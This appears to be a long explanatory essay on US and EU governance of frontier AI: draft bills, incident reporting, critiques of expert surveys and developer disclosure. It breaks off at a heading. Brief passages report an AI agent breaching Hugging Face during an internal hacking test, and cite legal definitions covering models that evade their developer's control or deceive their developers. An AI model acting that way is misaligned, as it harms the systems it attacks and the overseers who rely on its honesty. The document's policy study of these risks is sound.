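# Agreement and disagreement over governing frontier AI risks

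## What is being governed, by whom, and what counts as agreement?

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, standards, public institutions and company practices that shape how companies build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act covers these models. In the United States, President Biden addressed them in an executive order that his successor rescinded. State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and in early December 2026 several rival proposals were before Congress. Officials, researchers, advocates and companies agree on some points, chiefly that governments should know more about these systems and be better prepared to act when one causes serious harm. They disagree about how much regulation should follow and who should write it.

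### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models of the day. Its examples, from March 2025, include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both companies have since released far stronger models, so a definition by example becomes outdated within months.

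Legislators need a fixed threshold for which models to regulate, and they have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and a "large" frontier developer if that revenue exceeded $500 million.

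These numbers are a rough proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise policymakers to provide a way to change them. In July Obernolte and Trahan followed their draft with a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sorts the larger developers by AI spending as well as revenue. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. If someone finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, that model could fall below the thresholds.

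Catastrophic risk, in general use, is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI system. The harm could come about through misuse, when a person uses a model to make a weapon or attack computer networks, or through loss of control, when an AI system acts outside human direction. The June draft turns this into a legal test. There must be a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm must result from a frontier model doing one of the following:

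- giving help that is not publicly available toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Small changes in wording move this boundary substantially. In the June text, a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful oversight, so an attack that a criminal steered step by step seems not to count. The July bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons for which assistance counts. But it also narrows the test by requiring the harm to arise from a single incident and by no longer counting a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

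Many harms fall far below the threshold because they involve no deaths or property damage, such as a hiring system wrongly rejecting thousands of applicants or automation eliminating jobs. Congress has other proposals on those subjects, but a law on catastrophic risk does not cover them, and advocates disagree partly over whether such a law should come first. Experts also disagree about how likely the catastrophic harms are, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge.

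### The four groups

Most of the people in the debate belong to government, academia, industry or civil society (advocacy groups, think tanks and labor organizations). People within each group disagree with one another.

Party is only one of the dividing lines within government. Three Republicans and three Democrats put their names to the June draft, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. But the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy found the draft inadequate to the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. President Trump signed a scaled-back order on AI and cybersecurity that same week, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described his administration's view of the draft as unclear.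 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

Academics disagree about what the danger is. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe two stereotyped camps, Ethics and Alignment. The Ethics camp starts from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, and traces them to social causes. The Alignment camp starts from the prospect of a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human interests, with human extinction as the worst case, and looks mainly for technical remedies. Bristow and colleagues attribute the difference partly to judgments of probability. Alignment researchers generally think that continued progress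 will eventually allow someone to build agents that nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. Alignment work also tends to give more weight to the welfare of the greatest number, including future generations, while Ethics work tends to give more to the people who now bear most of the burden.

Bristow and colleagues present these camps to criticize the division between them. People hold views from both camps, disagree with their supposed allies, and divide over other questions, such as whether openly released models are dangerous or whether AI companies hold too much power for a democracy. The supposed opponents often agree on policy. Both want robust regulation, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same proposals.

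Much of this division also exists within civil society. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who work on present-day harms objected that the letter drew attention away from those harms and toward speculative risks. Civil rights groups, which focus on discrimination in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, have more in common with those critics than with the signatories. Worker and consumer advocates objected to the June draft for a different reason. The draft would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, and these advocates have argued that preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) takes away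 tools that states already use.

"Industry" covers businesses with little in common. Model developers would carry the new duties. Investors may hold stakes in many firms, including small ones, and so have their own reason to fear rules that a large developer could easily afford. Most companies only use AI, and the McGuireWoods lawyers tell them that the draft's frontier requirements would not apply to their daily operations. Industry, civil society, and labor groups were among the draft's opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Yet the Leadership Now Project, an organization of business leaders, called in November for mandatory incident reporting and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, as Lau and colleagues note.

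*How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that people in the field mean "radically different things" by artificial intelligence. Some expect systems that can soon do all human cognitive work unaided, while others think this is impossible or decline to take it seriously. People from these two groups could sign the same statement about the risks of AI with quite different systems in mind.

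### Four levels of agreement

A claim that "everyone agrees" about AI means little until one knows what they agree on. People may agree that a problem exists, or agree on a goal for policy. They may go further and agree that a particular measure should be law, which means settling who must do what, by when, and with what penalty for failure. Agreement on the problem or the goal, with the measure still open, is agreement in principle. People may also agree on the reasons for a measure, but they can support the same measure for different reasons.

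One example is the proposition that developers should report serious incidents. The problem it addresses became easier to see in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. A year earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had argued that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so somebody has to track what happens once models are in use.

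They also endorse the goal. They argue that a system for reporting adverse events would let officials monitor harms as they arise, use their existing legal powers, and identify where they need new ones. But they state that they are not arguing for or against any particular legislation, so accepting their case doesn't settle whether to support a given bill.

Legislators drafting a bill have to choose between compulsory and voluntary reporting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's survey, covers proposals ranging from the FRONTIER Act, which would make reporting compulsory, to a bill by Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, that would facilitate voluntary reports of AI flaws. Supporters of either proposal could truthfully tell an interviewer that they favor incident reporting.

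The compulsory schemes also differ in practical ways. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act, which California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the same month, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Because the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would cover such an event. The FRONTIER Act has no such general exclusion. It counts "loss of control"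 of a model as an incident, even in internal use, so it would probably apply, though the bill does not define the phrase.

The two sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, also changed what they counted as a critical safety incident. Their June draft included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. By late July they had replaced that item with actual harm from a catastrophic risk and added a new one for models that deceive their own developers. On a plain reading, a safeguard failure that hurt no one would have been reportable in June but not seven weeks later, unless it fell under another heading.

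People also want reports for different reasons. Someone worried about loss of control wants early warning. A security official may care most about the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need to copy it. An advocate for people whom AI systems have already harmed may want a public record with which to hold companies to account. All of them can support mandatory reporting in general, but their different reasons start to matter when someone drafts the text. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would be confidential, and Congress would receive only anonymized totals once a year. That would matter little to the security official, but it would remove most of what the advocate wanted.

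### Incompletely theorized agreement

Lawyers call agreement on a measure without agreement on its reasons an "incompletely theorized agreement". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal controversies often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Judges on a panel can decide a case this way even if they hold incompatible theories of justice. Sunstein thought the practice promoted social stability and let people who differ show each other respect.

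People can also agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech, and write it into a constitution while disagreeing about what it will require. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007), a later essay, distinguishes this from agreement on particular practices. Frontier AI bills contain both kinds of agreement. The 72-hour deadline is a particular practice, while the FRONTIER Act's standard of "acceptable" risk mitigation is abstract, requiring only that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An AI enthusiast and a pessimist can both vote for that standard because neither has to say whether the benefits do outweigh the risk. The bill leaves that judgment initially to licensed outside assessors.

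Scholars of AI policy have since applied the idea to the dispute between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with more distant ones. They recommend it when the underlying disagreement shows no sign of ending soon and a practical problem must be addressed before it is resolved. Rules against AI-generated disinformation are a good candidate. People can support the same rules either to protect public debate now or to keep society able to reason together when AI systems are far more powerful.

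The approach has drawbacks, as its proponents concede. Because the parties have not settled their reasons for agreeing, nobody knows exactly how far the agreement extends, and a new question can end it without warning. A quick bargain may also cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is a settlement on something like "developers should act responsibly", which hides the disagreement and gives officials nothing to enforce. The remedy is to tie the agreement to a concrete measure. The urgency is also open to objection, because someone who thinks serious AI risks are remote or imaginary has little reason to set the argument aside for the sake of speed.

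To pass a law, legislators need to agree on its measures more than on their reasons, because every yes vote counts the same. Obernolte and Trahan argued in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy can "only be built to last if it's written by both parties". A more immediate reason for the parties to work together is that from January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by the count of Lau and colleagues, with a Republican still in the White House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A frontier AI law will therefore need support from Republicans, whose reasons may have little to do with those of its Democratic sponsors. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. By the end of that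 month Trahan was rewriting it to preempt only weaker state laws and to widen incident reporting, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

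## What do surveys, interviews and consultations show?

Members of Congress are bargaining over particular texts, and their positions reveal little about what everyone else with a stake in frontier AI would accept. Researchers have tried to find out through questionnaires, interviews and analyses of comments sent to government. In most of this work, specialists strongly support measures that give outsiders more information about AI models, such as audits and incident reports. How strongly these findings count as evidence of support depends on who replied and how specific the questions were.

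### Expert ratings of safety measures

The best-known survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), ran in April and May 2023. The researchers invited 92 experts, mainly from academia, civil society and the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and received 51 replies. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "AGI labs", along with Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what such companies should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent took 11 minutes.

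Agreement was very high. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Support reached 98% for seven practices:

- assessing risks before deploying a model;
- testing models for dangerous capabilities;
- commissioning third-party audits of models;
- commissioning red teams, outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses;
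- restricting how people can use powerful models;
- monitoring models in use;
- reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it.

Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other laboratories also had strong support, with a mean score of 1.7. The only practice without majority support was notifying other laboratories before deploying a powerful model.

Laboratory staff gave a higher average rating (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), which is surprising because the laboratories would have to carry out the practices. Schuett and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse safety measures more strongly, but they caution that the groups had only 25, 13 and 13 members. The statistical evidence also looks weaker than the test result suggests. The published test statistics are far too large for a comparison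 of 25 people with 13, so the researchers must have compared individual ratings, which means one person inclined to tick "strongly agree" could count up to 50 times.

The groups did not differ significantly on any single statement, though some of their averages differed. Laboratory staff were lukewarm about notifying governments before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society). They were also less keen than other respondents on pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.4 against 1.9), but more willing to let researchers from rival laboratories examine a model before release. These gaps could be due to chance, but they show that a high overall average can coexist with reluctance about duties toward government.

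The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated it highly and discloses a minor conflict of interest in one of the evaluations. The abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists two main limitations: safety-minded people may have been over-represented, and abstract agreement is a poor guide to what people would do in practice. In extracts included in a forum post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, the evaluator wrote that the survey statements "mostly capture agreement in principle" and do not make respondents face trade-offs, such as whether they would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases.

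The other evaluator noticed that the design was partly circular. Schuett and colleagues took some of their statements from what laboratories already did or planned to do, and then asked laboratory staff whether laboratories should do these things. This might partly explain the high laboratory average. The evaluators also questioned the paper's conclusion that laboratories need to improve their risk management. The conclusion may well be true, but a survey of opinions about good practice does not measure what laboratories do.

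Schuett and colleagues had conceded much of this. Their list of experts probably leaned toward people they knew, and the experts chose whether to reply. They didn't ask for reasons. They also didn't specify when a laboratory should adopt a practice, so one respondent may have meant immediately and another only as AGI approached. They asked about registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" and deliberately left open which one. They suspected that such abstract wording raised agreement, but called this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of broadly supported practices. That is a reasonable defense of a survey meant to start work on standards, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that experts support a particular law.

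For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 experts and analyzed 76 complete responses. The respondents included specialists in AI safety, discrimination, democratic processes, critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. They judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four "systemic risks", a category from the EU's AI Act that is broader than catastrophic risk. The four were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public health and safety (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), and harmful bias and discrimination.

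Respondents rated incident reporting, which the researchers grouped with sharing security information, the most effective measure, with 70% to 91% expecting it to be effective, depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, 62% to 87% for third-party audits and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protections. Support was lower for outside limits on risk that would force a company to halt development or deployment (51% to 78%). Almost two-thirds of respondents included audits among the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

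The range of harms this support covers is more informative than its level. People concerned with discrimination and people concerned with biological weapons often disagree about priorities, yet more than 60% of respondents considered audits and incident reports effective against both kinds of harm. In written comments explaining their views, many respondents compared incident reporting with successful systems in industries such as aviation, and several wanted it to cover near misses. One feared that officials would receive more information than they could handle. Respondents also worried that audits lack standard evaluation methods and that auditors might not be independent or competent.

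Even this survey specified its measures loosely. Its description of incident reporting included near misses but identified the recipients only as "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". In July 2026, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors removed the general category of safeguard failures from their list of reportable incidents. An expert who rated incident reporting highly in the survey could therefore consider the sponsors' version inadequate.

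A larger problem is that Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the law compelled companies to adopt each measure, that the companies carried it out properly, and that a capable regulator supervised them. This isolates whether a measure could work, but it sets aside much of what divides politicians, including whether such a regulator exists. Several respondents objected that everything depended on these assumptions. The researchers did not systematically ask about costs, and they warn that someone who thinks a measure would reduce a risk may still oppose it.

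They also report that at least 91% of respondents considered every measure technically feasible. That figure counts everyone who did not tick "not feasible", an option that covered only whether scientific or technical understanding was mature enough, not whether a small company could afford the measure or a government could enforce it. People from industry, who might have raised these issues, made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% (six people) of those who replied. Another 29 people started the long questionnaire, sent out in August, but did not finish it.

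### Reasons and reservations in interviews

Questionnaires measure how strongly people agree but usually reveal much less about why. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, but their samples are smaller. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The interviews were about AI systems that can do AI research. Such systems might design better successors, which would then design even better ones, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

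Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Participants did not agree on a remedy, and were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments once an AI system crossed them. They thought red lines were difficult to write because a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, gradually stops reflecting the danger it is supposed to represent, while an abstract one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. They also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and worried that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

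Participants who were skeptical of red lines often preferred transparency. They suggested mandatory reports on progress in automating AI research, more visibility into models that companies use only internally, and continued human oversight. A researcher at a nonprofit would "rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". A participant at a frontier company argued that any fixed limit would probably look silly in hindsight. People who disagree about how dangerous the technology is could still support reporting for these reasons, which the questionnaires could not have revealed.

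Field and colleagues' figures are less reliable than the reasons their participants gave. Their abstract says that almost all participants favored transparency-based measures. In their results, they count five people who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. Both statements can be true, since someone may want both reporting and red lines, but five of 25 is a much smaller finding than almost all. A similar gap appears on whether companies will keep research-capable models to themselves. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. In the results, ten of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six gave a qualified answer.

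The interview results depend partly on how each participant's answers were interpreted. One researcher developed the categories alone, and a language model, Claude, sorted the transcripts into positions for the charts. Recruitment also limits the results, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through professional connections or recommendations from earlier participants. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people with contrary views, which helps to map the arguments but makes the counts an unreliable guide to how common each view is in the profession. They do not claim to have found a consensus among AI researchers.

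Interviewees at companies and universities differed markedly. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, and some said their employers encouraged discussion of the risks. Academics more often saw major obstacles, and one said that a colleague who raised the subject risked being dismissed as a crackpot. The difference may have changed since, because the interviews took place about ten months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

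### Specialists outside the AI field

Other surveys cover people who advise governments or would have to act for them. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, began a project on how national security professionals see advanced AI, including the chance of losing control of it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents the results, which IST released in September 2026. The sample was 111 practitioners and policymakers, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

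IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 87% of respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information from open or commercially available sources, but only 6% placed this among the top three threats to national security. IST suggests this may be partly because policymakers lack access to technical expertise. One respondent complained that they depended on industry voices and had "no independent capacity for evaluation". This is a direct argument for giving government its own testers, though it comes from a single comment.

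The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the year 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, write that these experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the capabilities that could be coming. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, also by Brandt and Segal, explains that the survey asked for predictions about frontier AI, governance structures and the global order. Two people could both predict that governance will fail but want opposite responses, such as a strict licensing system or faster development by friendly countries.

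A European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), came closer to asking experts to choose between policies. It is a policy Delphi, in which a panel of experts answers successive rounds of questions. In the second round, the panel showed little agreement with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation through standardization, with a mean score of 1.95. On a separate question about keeping EU regulation flexible, the panel gave updating it through implementing and delegated acts a mean importance score of 3.94. However, the published totals and averages imply only 18 or 19 answers per question, and rejecting self-regulation does not settle what should replace it.

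### Public comments and invited meetings

A public consultation is better evidence than a survey of what respondents want from government, because they can raise whatever they like instead of answering on subjects the researchers chose. In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its planned AI Action Plan, and it later published 10,068 comments. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to sort the whole collection. The model assigned each commenter to Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and each comment to one or two of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate".

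Industry and civil society both wanted investment in education and workforce development, and both treated public trust as a condition for wide use of AI. Their views on documentation also overlapped. Google supported technical reports and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its uses). The U.S. Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, wanted records of data sources, algorithms and decision-making so that outsiders could trace how a system reached a result. Universities and companies both connected AI with American competitiveness.

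Companies and civil society groups disagreed over how much the law should require. IBM encouraged voluntary impact assessments in place of mandatory third-party audits, while the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable bias audits. Civil society groups also wanted people harmed by AI systems to have a way to get redress. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. Many of them asked Congress or the administration to preempt state laws, whereas civil society groups tended to welcome experiments in the states. Carvão and colleagues conclude that alignment between industry and civil society is limited and mostly rhetorical.

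Industry was also divided, with considerable disagreement over mandatory testing. Anthropic argued that developers should have to test their systems if there is evidence that AI poses critical national security risks, and it wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, opposed complex compliance regimes and preferred penalties for people who use AI to do harm.

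Laboratory staff strongly supported safety practices in the 2023 survey, while OpenAI and Meta, two of the companies it counted as AGI labs, warned the White House in 2025 about excessive regulation. These positions can be consistent, because survey respondents answered anonymously and as individuals about what laboratories should do, whereas the submissions are official company positions on what government should do. For example, an employee can favor outside audits while the employer lobbies against a law that requires them.

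The classification also has weaknesses. It placed 9,318 of the 9,583 comments left after filtering under civil society, a category that included private individuals, academics, advocacy groups and governments, but also companies outside the technology sector and every trade association. A business lobby asking for light regulation therefore counted as civil society in the machine analysis. The close reading kept industry associations separate, and its account of what civil society wants is based largely on 11 submissions from universities, advocacy organizations and think tanks.

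In a trial comparison, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of commenter in about 99% of cases and on the outlook in about 85%. Two models can agree and both be wrong, however, and the paper reports only a few corrections by hand. The instructions also influenced the results. The researchers told the model to label comments that stressed American leadership as national security views, even if they mentioned risk governance, unless they focused clearly on fairness or ethics. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI a scam with no place in America's future. That comment expressed an opinion about policy, and removing others like it leaves fewer outright opponents of AI in the data, although hundreds of other deeply hostile comments remained.

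Carvão and colleagues describe the consultation responses as a representative snapshot of American opinion. This claims too much, because an open consultation collects views from people with the time and motive to write, not from a sample of the general public. Incident reporting is not among the paper's five main themes, but respondents did not have to mention it, so its absence is not evidence of opposition.

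Organizers of meetings have more control than officials running an open consultation, because they choose the participants. In January 2025 the organization Fathom brought 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) records particularly strong consensus that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs better AI literacy and education. Participants also broadly supported creating secure facilities where third parties could test frontier models, and hiring more technical experts into government. Many, perhaps most, favored guardrails and testing requirements to deal with the most extreme risks in advance, although many also feared that overregulation would stifle innovation. They disagreed about whether to recruit skilled immigrants or train Americans first, and about how far government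 should mobilize private companies as it has in past national crises.

Fathom invited the guests and wrote the summary, "Toward a Wide Middle Way", and said it hoped to draw out areas of consensus. People who want AI development to stop, or who want government to stay out of it, may have had little reason to attend. The summary describes agreement in phrases such as "strong consensus" and "the prevailing sense", so a reader cannot tell whether 100 or 170 of the guests held a view. It describes one idea as "less explicitly stated but repeatedly implied". Most people in Washington would find it hard to publicly oppose American leadership, the firmest point of agreement.

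Events can also influence the views that organizers then record. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people attending an event. In the online discussion of the survey, its author accepted that material attendees had recently encountered had influenced some of them, though many had probably considered the questions beforehand. Such meetings can still help participants find allies and test proposals on one another, but the results are evidence only about the people who attended.

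### What the methods can show

The table sets each study against the levels of agreement described earlier: agreement on the problem, the goal, the measure and the reasons.

| Study | Respondents | Level of agreement measured | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 of 92 invited experts, about half from AI laboratories | Goal: what companies should do, with no cost or deadline | Safety-minded sample; some statements came from laboratories' own practices |
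| Uuk and colleagues | 76 of 303 invited experts | Expected effect of a measure, not support for adopting it | Few people from industry; assumption of competent enforcement |
| Field and colleagues | 25 of 182 invited AI researchers | Problem and reasons, with some views on measures | Recruitment partly through networks; one person developed the categories |
| Tkeshelashvili | 111 national security practitioners and policymakers | Problem | Perspective of one professional field |
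| Brandt and Segal | 350 foreign policy experts | Problem: whether governance is prepared | Perspective of one professional field; predictions, not preferences |
| *Governing rapid technological change* | About 18 or 19 panelists per question | Goal: direction of EU policy | Very small panel |
| Carvão and colleagues | 10,068 comments, 45 of them read closely | Measures and reasons that commenters chose to raise | Self-selection; trade groups counted as civil society |
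| Fathom | 180 invited guests | Problem and goal | Organizer chose the guests and wrote the summary |

The similar results of these studies are less persuasive because the studies were not independent. The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues took many of its 27 measures from the work of Schuett and colleagues, and Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both surveys. Rishi Bommasani, another co-author of the 2024 survey, also led the California report that endorsed incident reporting. Three other co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause and later funded IST's survey. Audits and incident reports may have repeatedly won support partly because researchers from one community consulted people they knew.

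Support for better information looks real among specialists. The 2024 respondents included experts on discrimination and democracy, and some of the interviewed researchers came to favor transparency on their own after rejecting stricter rules. However, these samples cannot establish how common this support is in any wider group.

The two surveys of safety measures did not offer respondents a choice between versions of a measure, such as a confidential report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours or a report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Respondents also weren't asked whether they would accept a three-year ban on state regulation in exchange for mandatory audits, or how long a product delay an audit would justify. Researchers could put such alternatives to the same people and vary the drawbacks. For now, 98% support for third-party audits is evidence that experts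 in 2023 shared a goal, but a legislator can't infer from it how many of them would back a particular bill.

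## What information do governments need from developers?

Specialists support audits and incident reports because the developer of a frontier model knows how the training went, what the model can do and what has gone wrong with it, while officials mostly learn what the developer chooses to publish. Legislators have tried to narrow this gap with published safety plans, documentation for each model, confidential risk reports, incident reports, and legal protection for employees who raise concerns.

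### What developers know and officials do not

Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, what data it has gathered and what behavior it will reward. During training, it can test unfinished versions and watch new abilities appear. Afterwards, it has the full results of its safety tests, a record of how customers misuse the model, and experience using the model in its own work. Outsiders usually can't examine a model closely until the company releases it, and they may never be able to if the company keeps it for internal use.

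*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what developers should report and to whom. Only government bodies would receive descriptions of current and planned training runs, including the model's architecture, computing power, data and training objectives, because these are commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and accounts of incidents and near misses. The public record contained few near misses. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from systems already in use.

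President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required companies building models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Kolt and colleagues point out that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain. Under the state laws that followed, reporting starts at a later stage. The first of these laws, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), does not require developers to announce training runs.

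The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined what remains hidden when companies use AI models to develop better ones. Its August 2026 report lists five kinds of information that would help outsiders:

- measures of general AI capabilities and of the science behind them;
- measures of how well models perform AI research;
- how much of its own research each company has handed over to AI;
- how companies manage the resulting risks, and what incidents occur;
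- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

American law requires almost no public disclosure of the first three. Companies used to disclose more voluntarily. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published detailed information on the architecture, training and data of GPT-3, an early language model.

The four groups want this information for different reasons. Officials cannot write sensible rules for a technology they do not understand. Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which failed to address foundation models. Developers can learn from one another's failures, and a careful developer gains if disclosure puts pressure on a careless rival. Academics need test results and methods to check what companies claim, and civil society groups want a public record of failures.

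### Published safety plans and model documentation

Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

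A published plan lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the California law sets no minimum, so a company with an undemanding plan can still fully comply. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements. Plans also contain little information about companies' daily practice, which is the main reason for adding audits.

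Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the full text for five years, but it does not require them to send that text to the state. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, so that officials could check whether the redactions were reasonable.

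California requires every frontier developer to publish documentation with each new model, covering basic facts such as its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card or model card that contains all this meets these requirements, so companies that already publish one may have little to add.

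This documentation is due only when a company deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use. A model used only inside the company needs no such documentation, however capable it is. For other models, the company may publish the documentation on the day of release, which gives officials no time to prepare. The documentation also need not cover training data or computing power. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

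### Confidential risk reports

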